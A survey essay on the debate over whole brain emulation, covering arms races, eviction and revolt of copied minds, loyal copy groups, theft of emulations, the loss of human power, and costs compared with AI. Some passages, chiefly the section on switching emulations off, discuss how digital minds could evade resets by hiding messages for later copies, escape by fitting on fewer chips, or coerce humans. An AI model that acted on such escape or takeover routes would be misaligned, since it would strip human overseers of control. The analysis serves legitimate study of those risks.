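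Governments that fell behind in developing emulations might not believe they were safe. Hanson's comparison with industrial Britain is not reassuring, since Britain ruled India and forced China to open its ports. Shulman expected that a state able to disarm all others safely would usually do so, and a government that fell behind could hardly rule that out. In *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) wrote that one of the two greatest uncertainties about emulation was whether the surrounding culture would become cooperative or competitive. Their informed guess was that moderately cooperative use was the most likely outcome.

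Shulman said that such a race could end safely only through coordination, such as treaties with inspections, or through trust in the leader's motives. Inspection would be easiest early on. Inspectors could easily find an emulation that drew 14 megawatts, though they would have to see what its chips were running to tell it from an ordinary AI data centre. But an emulation that needed only 100 chips would draw about 70 kilowatts, and a government could hide it in an office block. Countries would therefore need to agree on inspections early, while emulations were still too expensive for most people to worry about them.

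### The eviction problem

In Hanson's peaceful scenario, emulations rent their hardware and lose it when they can't pay. Yudkowsky doubted that minds more numerous, faster and cleverer than biological humans would let those humans trade them like goods for even a week. Shulman developed this objection in *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, a post in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection.

Shulman imagined millions of copies of a programmer called Alice running in one of Google's server farms, all specialising in the same programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of another programmer, Bob, can do the work more cheaply, and Google prepares to evict the Alices. They are a close-knit group facing death at the same time, and many other emulations expect the same fate. Shulman thought they might turn to politics or violence to take property from its owners. If their owners could make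 them submit, he argued, somebody could use the same methods to build an obedient army and take over the world.

Hanson denied this in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*. He wrote that people with ordinary personalities have accepted slavery, starvation and mass killing in many poor societies, most of which weren't totalitarian. Lenders could also make revolts less likely by fitting hardware with devices that track and disable it, as some lenders do with cars. They could introduce new versions slowly, house copies in different places if they would become obsolete at the same time, and train each clan for several jobs so that no single change ended it. They could test emulations in virtual revolts before hiring them, or let copies of the same person own the hardware and switch it off. If emulations insisted, lenders could promise them retirement at slow speed.

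Shulman's conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a landlord evicting a tenant can get help from police, courts and other emulations that want the contracts enforced. A dictator ruling the world would have nobody above the emulated police to keep them loyal. But some of Hanson's methods would help a dictator too, since a simulated revolt that identifies unreliable programmers would also identify unreliable soldiers.

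Hanson's historical examples fit a later world better than the first years of emulation. The first emulations would be copies of people from modern societies, with modern ideas about their rights and no tradition of accepting an early death. There would also be far fewer of them, because running millions of Alices would require either emulations that cost far less than break-even or much more hardware than the world has in 2026.

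### Superorganisms

Related copies might voluntarily accept deletion to serve their shared aims. Shulman (2010) calls a group of such copies a superorganism, by analogy with ant or bee colonies.

The group would start with a saved copy of someone whose loyalties it had tested in staged situations, and run as many copies as it needed. Before experience could change a copy's values, the copy would let the group delete it and replace it with a fresh one. The group could staff a whole army, civil service or police force this way, with far less risk that the members would develop competing aims.

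Shulman thought enough people might agree to these terms, partly because of their views on personal identity. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman acknowledges that the cases aren't quite the same, because a deleted copy would leave behind other copies that had separate experiences. Others might agree for the sake of a cause. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so many times if another copy could always take up her life.

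Even selfish people would have reason to make their copies care about one another. If Alice creates two copies and cares about them equally, she doesn't want either to cheat the other. Competition would favour groups that cooperated well. A firm that invented a better way to train emulations would lose most of its profit if the trained copies multiplied freely and drove down their own wages. Members of a superorganism, a group of copies that cooperate closely, could refrain from this without a court to stop them, and the group could spend the profit on further improvements.

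Shulman also thought superorganisms would be more willing to fight. In his example, a country could destroy its enemy completely with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of its own population. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, whereas a superorganism could treat the losses like the everyday deletion of its members and replace them.

The example makes war look too easy to recover from. Recovering from a 90 per cent loss would take just over three doublings. That is a little over three months if the stock of chips doubles every month, but nearly three years at the ten-month doubling time projected for AI chips, and other countries could attack in the meantime. Shulman expects the spoils of war to speed up rebuilding, but an attack that completely destroyed the enemy might leave little to take. Ordinary emulations would not necessarily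 be so afraid either, because those with copies saved in a safe place would mostly lose recent memories.

Resetting a superorganism's members to a saved state helps keep them loyal, but it also erases their later memories. A guard can start each day from the same state, but a general or a negotiator needs to remember earlier days. The most powerful members would therefore run longest between resets, giving their values the most time to change. Hanson pointed out in 2008 that twins quarrel and ideological movements split.

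Using only one person's copies also means that a single undetected flaw affects all of them. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the tests have missed something that would make a person disloyal in a crisis. An army copied from that person has a 5 per cent chance of rebelling as a whole. An army copied equally from 20 such people has a 64 per cent chance that at least one group will rebel, but almost no chance that they all will, provided their flaws are independent. An enemy who stole one copy could also try thousands of threats and arguments on it until one worked, then use the same one on the other copies.

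Despite these weaknesses, copies could make surveillance much more intrusive. Shulman imagines one police copy for each resident of a country. The United States would need about 340 million emulations, which at $2 an hour each would cost about $6 trillion a year, or roughly a fifth of its output. Even an ambitious dictator couldn't yet afford that, but watching only journalists, officers and political opponents could cost much less.

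The same reliability might help keep the peace. Shulman proposes that two countries that distrust each other form joint inspection teams, each with copies from both sides. The teams would run inside a program whose code anyone could examine, and could send only short, public messages, so that they couldn't hide secrets in them. Regular resets would erase whatever military secrets the inspectors had seen, but inspectors from either side could still report a violation. This would make the treaties Shulman had wanted in 2008 workable, but both countries would have to trust the computers running the inspectors.

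### Theft and open research

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) focuses on computer security and explores several scenarios. *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science-fiction forum, singles out one, "The Attacker Always Wins", as disturbing. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, but they expect it to make relations between states more unstable if computing time is easy to steal.

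An emulation that could break into other people's computers wouldn't have to earn enough to rent hardware for each new copy, as an honest one would. If each copy took over enough hardware every week to run one more, a single emulation could become 400,000 in less than 19 weeks. But scattered home computers wouldn't work, because an emulation needs a great deal of memory and fast links between its chips. On 2026 hardware, it would have to take over a data centre with 20,000 chips unnoticed. As emulations came to need fewer chips, far more places would have enough hardware to steal.

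Thieves could also take an emulation itself. Sending its 3.5 petabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three days, and a careful operator should notice that much traffic. But the emulation would also fit on about 120 large disk drives, which one employee could carry away in a car. The thieves would get a finished worker without paying for the scan or the years of research on cell models. If they took an emulation of one of the project's engineers, it could also explain how the technology worked, although they would have to persuade or coerce it to help.

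A rival state with its own data centres could use a stolen emulation immediately, while a criminal gang might have to wait until the cost of running one fell. Theft would therefore first reduce the leader's advantage over other powerful states, and only later give private groups access to emulations. It would also make the leader's position much harder to defend, since a rival would need to steal an emulation only once. A government that feared theft might keep its emulations on isolated computers, but then it could sell little of their work.

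Eckersley and Sandberg consider whether researchers should publish their methods and code. They conclude that openness makes emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, because it prevents one group from building a lead in secret and each owner can still protect their own emulations. If people can't secure those computers, openness may make emulation more dangerous, because it gives the same knowledge to people who would run emulations on stolen hardware or kidnap other people's copies. Eckersley and Sandberg give reasons to think that security is achievable, and tentatively recommend open research.

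Like Hanson, they would prefer emulation to arrive early, while computers are still slow. They also suggest, with less confidence, scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because emulations would then start from a larger initial population. If that population included copies of many different people, no one clan could easily dominate. The recommendation to publish is harder to apply, because nobody can prove that future computers will be secure, and researchers can't withdraw a design once they have published it.

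### Living on capital and law

Biological humans could also lose power without a theft, a coup or a war. Once emulations did most of the work, humans would live mainly on rent, dividends and government payments, and their comfort would depend on laws that emulations increasingly wrote and enforced.

In the 2008 exchange, Hanson expected self-interest to restrain the powerful, as it always had. He asked whether his critics really couldn't imagine great inequality without the poor immediately exterminating the rich. He argued that anyone who could save some capital would gain enormously from letting emulations multiply freely.

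Biological humans could grow much richer and still lose their influence. Suppose wealth earned 45 per cent a year, the growth rate in Hanson's model, and humans spent or lost to fees five percentage points of that, while everyone else reinvested everything. After 20 years, humans would be over 800 times richer, but their share of the world's wealth would have halved. After several more 20-year periods, even rich humans would own too little to influence what emulations did.

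Voting power could shift faster. If emulations started at 400,000 and their number doubled every ten months, they would outnumber today's eight billion people in just under 12 years. Shulman thought democracies would have to choose between denying emulations the vote and handing political power to them. Giving each copy a vote would also let anyone with enough chips create a majority.

Even emulations who wanted to be fair might impoverish biological humans. If the world produced ten times as much as it does now and a government divided the income equally among eight billion people and a trillion emulations, each would get about $1,200 a year. An emulation whose hardware cost ten cents an hour could live on that, but most people couldn't. Shulman observed in 2008 that ordinary egalitarian redistribution would leave humans below subsistence.

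*Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an article from Scientific American's former blog network, argues that clever emulations should find a way to take all of biological humans' investment income, and that humans would then die out unless the emulations gave them welfare. The article doesn't explain how emulations would take the income, but they could plausibly do it by managing the investments, advising the owners and judging the disputes, since few people could check their work.

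Hanson's best defence is still that emulations would rely on the same institutions as humans, since they too would save, lend and sign contracts, and would want courts to protect them. But Shulman thought the power to take property depended more on numbers, skill and weapons than on legal ownership. Emulations could also write a law that applied only to biological humans. Today's workers tolerate pensions partly because they expect to grow old, but emulations would have no similar reason to protect biological humans, since they wouldn't expect to become them.

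Retired emulations could give humans some protection. If millions of them lived on savings at slow speed, working emulations who hoped to join them would have a personal reason to protect people who owned property but did no work. Many early emulations would also have living children or friends, but these ties would weaken as copies of copies with no memory of those people took over more of the work.

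### When humans could still switch them off

Biological humans would start with considerable control. The first emulations would live in a few large data centres and depend on other people for chips, electricity and repairs. An emulation that needed 20,000 chips could hardly escape, because few other places could run it. An operator could inspect its saved states, test copies of it and stop it at any time. Daily resets would make it hard for an emulation to plan a revolt, although it could hide messages in its notes for later copies.

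But only the few people who operated or guarded the data centres would have this control. Everyone else would depend on them, or on a government that regulated them. A project in a close race might also keep running emulations it distrusted, because stopping would let a rival get ahead.

Control over individual emulations would weaken as the technology improved. Emulations that ran reliably for longer would have time to form plans and alliances. One that fitted on 100 chips could hide in many more places, and once thieves or foreign governments had copies, switching off the original would achieve little. Employers might also rely on emulations to run banks, hospitals and power grids, so switching the emulations off would hurt biological humans too.

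Emulations would depend on physical labour for longer. People would have to mine copper, repair power lines and run chip factories until robots could do all of this, so emulations that killed off biological humans before then would eventually stop running. But they wouldn't have to leave those humans in charge. They could pay people to do the work or, as Shulman suggested, force them to do it by making them wear cameras, microphones and remote-controlled bombs.

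Once robots could build and repair more robots, power stations and chip factories, biological humans could stop emulations only by force. In the later world Hanson describes, most emulations live in a few dense cities, and Scientific American notes that a few large bombs could destroy nearly all of them. Governments that still controlled nuclear weapons could threaten emulations long after humans had stopped being useful to them. That threat would last only while human officers, not emulated ones, commanded the weapons and the emulations kept no copies of themselves outside those cities.

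## What changes if advanced AI arrives before emulations?

Most arguments about growth and wages assume that human work is still valuable when emulations arrive. Hanson made this condition explicit in the title of his 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*. He thought designing intelligence from scratch might be so hard that computers would match the brain's power long before programmers could match its software. He expected investors to pay for emulations because, without AI, they would be productive workers. Having loyal human-level AI, he wrote, would be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as yourself, and there would be hardly any point in working. Emulations would then have hardly any point in working either.

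AI developers have since got round the difficulty Hanson described by training their systems on huge amounts of data. The systems gain abilities that nobody had to understand first, which is the advantage he saw in copying a brain.

### Which is likely to come first

Hanson still favoured emulations when *The Age of Em* was new. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he calls them "a good guess" for the source of the next great economic transition, sometime in the next century. He has also bet on them against Joshua Fox. The bet comes due when machines with human-level general intelligence first control more computing power than biological humans do, counting people's brains as computers. If emulations, or AI closely derived from them, control most of the machines' computing power at that point, Fox pays Hanson what $3,000 invested in shares on the day of the bet is then worth.

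Human-level AI could exist for years before AI chips match the combined computing power of all human brains. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, eight billion brains would together perform about 200 times as many operations as the 40 million AI chips projected for the end of 2026 could at their peak. If the chips' total computing power doubled every ten months, they would need more than six years to catch up.

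Hanson has a second bet, with Matthew Barnett, on whether emulations will come before AI built from scratch. Barnett posted the question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* on the forecasting site Metaculus, where 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3 per cent chance around September 2024. The bets don't show that Hanson thinks emulations will probably come first, since a bet can be worth taking at long odds.

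In an essay for Asimov Press, Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, gives dates he calls optimistic. If researchers first succeed with a small brain such as a fly's, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains rather than copy one individual. Such emulations would have no career experience to draw on, so an emulated lawyer might take even longer.

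*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) estimates that the world spends $100 billion to $200 billion a year on AI research, and probably only a few tens of millions on emulation itself. It suggests that spending on the scale of AI's would bring emulation noticeably closer, but that nobody is likely to provide it before human-level AI arrives.

The same author expects human-level AI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and says that everyone who has thought about the question seems to expect emulations to come later. Hanson's bets are at least a partial exception. But if the author's dates are right, emulations have little chance of coming first unless AI progress stalls or governments stop it.

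### How much AI could speed up emulation

Schons doubts that AI will bring his dates forward by much. Emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps, and many consist of handling tissue, which can go no faster than the chemistry allows. Researchers also learn much of the craft through years of practice.

The LessWrong post considers how long emulation would take if very capable AI arrived tomorrow and removed every delay except the physical ones. The slowest part might be learning how neurons change. Researchers would need many measurements of how a neuron of a given type and state changes when it receives particular signals. To collect them, they would grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, preserve them and examine their molecules. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many are enough. Each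 batch of neurons also takes one to three months to mature, whatever the budget.

The author allows three to twelve months for this work, two to four months for trying the whole method on a mouse, and two to four months for scanning a human brain. The steps mostly have to be done in order, so the total is seven to twenty months. The author thinks about six months might be possible if nearly everything worked the first time and somebody spent around $10 billion on equipment, but considers more than a year realistic.

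AI could replace some of the experiments by simulating the molecules in a synapse. With current methods, a million simulations would cost between $20 billion and $2 trillion, far more than the experiments. Better algorithms might make the simulations cheaper than the experiments, but they can't make the living neurons used in the experiments mature faster.

A year still looks optimistic for developing an emulation that anyone would employ. A few months of tests on mice would reveal little about whether an emulated person would stay sane for years. Many delays would also remain if AI only matched human researchers. Somebody would also have to want to spend the $10 billion, but the investors in Hanson's story wanted workers, and by then they could rent AI instead.

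### Competing with AI on price

An emulation would find ordinary desk work only if it cost less than both AI and people. The LessWrong post compares its central estimate for running one emulation, 20,000 H100s at a total of $40,000 an hour, with three alternatives.

| What the buyer wants | With an emulation | Alternative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of senior professional work | $8,000 to $40,000 | $200 for a human | 40 to 200 |
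| A 2,000-word memo | several hours at $40,000 | 3 to 9 cents for an AI model | about a million |
| The use of 20,000 H100s | one emulation | 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model | 1,250 to 2,500 |

The memo price assumes that AI companies charge $10 to $30 per million tokens (fragments of words) and that the memo takes 3,000 tokens. The last row assumes that each model copy occupies 8 to 16 H100s. If the leading models of 2028 to 2030 need 100 H100s per copy, the same chips could run only 200 copies.

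These comparisons are not all like for like, and each has weaknesses. The first leaves out AI. The memo price covers only the finished text, and a model that reasoned and redrafted at length might use a hundred times as many tokens, which would cut the ratio from a million to ten thousand. The last row counts copies but doesn't measure their work, and a copy may be much faster than a person at one task and very bad at another. These corrections are large, but for work that AI can do well, none of them brings the price of an emulation close to that of AI.

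Cheaper chips wouldn't close the cost gap between emulations and AI, because they would make AI cheaper too. Suppose an AI model running on 16 H100s did as much work in an hour as a professional. Renting those chips would cost $32 an hour. To match that cost, an emulation working at human speed would also have to run on 16 chips. They have about 1.3 terabytes of fast memory in total, whereas estimates of what one emulation needs start at about 1,000 terabytes.

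The author also expects AI to keep pulling ahead of emulations. Evolution had to build brains from cells that signal slowly and learn only in ways their chemistry allows, and much of a brain's activity is unrelated to abstract thought. A faithful emulation would inherit all of this. AI developers can design around it, and the author thinks their progress is unlikely to stop at the point where AI can help build emulations.

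If that is right, a few thousand expensive early emulations would barely affect wages or growth. Hanson's growth equations apply to any machine that can replace workers, so the acceleration they predict would begin with AI.

### Who might still want an emulation

Some customers would want an emulation of a particular person. The LessWrong author thinks the case for emulations has to rest on a person's identity, values or way of reflecting, because AI could supply general mental work more cheaply. A company might want its late founder's judgement, and a dying billionaire might want to go on living. A fortune of $7 billion, earning 5 per cent a year, could cover the annual cost of about $350 million indefinitely. With customers like these, emulations would enter the economy gradually, and more as rich residents than as cheap workers.

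Governments might also want emulated copies of trusted people to supervise AI systems. The author doubts that the copies would deserve more trust than the AI, because researchers can see more of what happens inside an AI system than inside an emulation and will have spent far more effort on testing it. An emulation whose simulated brain chemistry is slightly wrong might be "effectively drunk or insane".

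Emulations would have better prospects if governments halted AI development. If a halt has the same chance h of collapsing each month, and building an emulation takes T months, the halt lasts long enough with probability:

P = e^(−hT)

If T is 12 months, the chance is 37 per cent when halts last one year on average and 82 per cent when they last five. Finishing a short time Δ sooner raises the chance by about hΔe^(−hT). This gain is largest when the average halt lasts as long as the building work. The author guesses that spending $100 million before human-level AI arrives would save 0.3 months, which would raise the chance by at most 0.9 percentage points.

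One estimate gives only a 1 per cent chance that copies of trusted people would help to make AI safer and that governments could agree on a halt, based on multiplying two guesses of 10 per cent. The economic effect also depends on when the halt begins. The estimate that emulations could be built in 12 months assumes that human-level AI already exists, and if people could keep using that AI during the halt, it would still be cheaper than emulations. If the halt began earlier, human work would keep its value, but emulation might take decades, and the halt would have to last that long.

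Emulations might also become much cheaper to run if engineers trained smaller neural networks to copy them. To match a model that runs on 8 to 16 chips, the smaller network would have to use 1,250 to 2,500 times less hardware than the central estimate. The author could not work out how much compression is possible, but expects even a compressed emulation to be less competitive than AI designed for the job, because a network that faithfully copies human thinking also copies its inefficiencies. A network that reproduced only a person's behaviour would be another AI model trained on human data, not an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, although the person's family or loyal clients might not care about the difference.

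### A more sudden arrival

AI could shorten the warning people get. On Schons's optimistic dates, about a decade separates the first mouse emulation from the first human one. On the LessWrong author's schedule, the gap could be a few months. Companies would also have built enormous data centres for AI. The 100 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2027 could run only 5,000 emulations if each needed 20,000 chips, but a million if AI engineers cut the requirement to 100 chips.

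Emulations would still have to outbid the AI systems already using those chips, so they could arrive abruptly and change little.

Emulations would be more disruptive if AI became very good at neuroscience while remaining poor at most other work. Specialised software already helps trace neurons. According to Asimov Press, Google Research's PATHFINDER program reduces the human effort of correcting wiring maps about 80-fold. In one sample of human cortex, experts had spent over three and a half hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. An 80-fold saving would leave nearly four billion hours, or a year's full-time work for about two million people. A few more advances of that size could remove this obstacle without producing AI that could replace a lawyer. If similar tools revealed how synapses change, emulations could arrive while human wages were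 still high and chips were plentiful, which are the conditions for a sudden jump in the workforce.

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon suggested that a partly controlled AI system might produce emulations, which would then help design more sophisticated AI.

### Partial emulations as a source of AI

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that emulation research might also speed up AI long before it produced a working emulation of a person. According to the paper, solving nearly all of the problems in emulation would be very good, but solving 5 to 95 per cent of them would be quite bad, because it is much easier to get some of the brain's capabilities into a computer than all of them. For example, a model of the cortex that learned quickly but had no stable personality would be useless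 as an employee but could be very valuable to an AI company.

Salamon pointed out that better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would help people build brain-like AI as well as emulations. She was unsure whether brain-like AI or emulations would benefit more.

The historical record suggests that the effect is small. The LessWrong post lists 20 major advances in deep learning, the approach behind today's AI, only two of which drew directly on neuroscience: the original idea of a neural network, from 1958, and a type of network widely used for images, from 1989. Five others have a weak connection, and 13 have none, including the transformer, the design used in most large language models. The post estimates that neuroscience now contributes about 3 per cent of AI progress on average, with zero the single most likely figure. On that basis, $100 million spent on emulation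 research would bring human-level AI forward by about a day.

That record dates from a time when nobody had a complete wiring diagram of any mammal's brain, let alone a model of one that could learn. Such a model might teach AI developers more than earlier neuroscience did. The author considers a 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years, which would speed up AI by a year per decade on average, and calls this generous. Such a discovery would matter most if current AI methods had stalled. A stall is also one of the few ways emulations could come first, so the conditions that gave emulations a head start would also make it more likely that half-finished emulations revived AI.

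### Emulated AI researchers

Even if emulations came first, they might not stay ahead for long. In her talk, Salamon called emulation "not a stable state". She argued that if human researchers can design human-level AI, emulated researchers can design it faster. Emulations would then lead only until they succeeded, unless everyone somehow stopped the research for good.

How long that takes depends on how much work remains and how well a large group can share it. Suppose 10,000 human researchers would need another 20 years. If 400,000 emulated researchers together made progress 40 times as fast, they would finish in six months. If they duplicated so much work that progress rose only with the square root of their number, they would need a little over three years. AI research also needs chips for experiments, and halving the number of emulations to free up chips would extend the second estimate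 to about four and a half years.

Emulations would have a strong reason to resist AI, since it would take their jobs. But any company or country that went ahead with AI anyway could replace its emulated workers at lower cost.

Salamon still thought emulations would probably improve the chances of a safe outcome, because a project with a lead could use them to prepare. She said the United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb. A four-year lead would give emulated researchers running at a thousand times human speed 4,000 years to work on making AI safe. At five times human speed, which 2026 hardware might allow, they would have 20 years.
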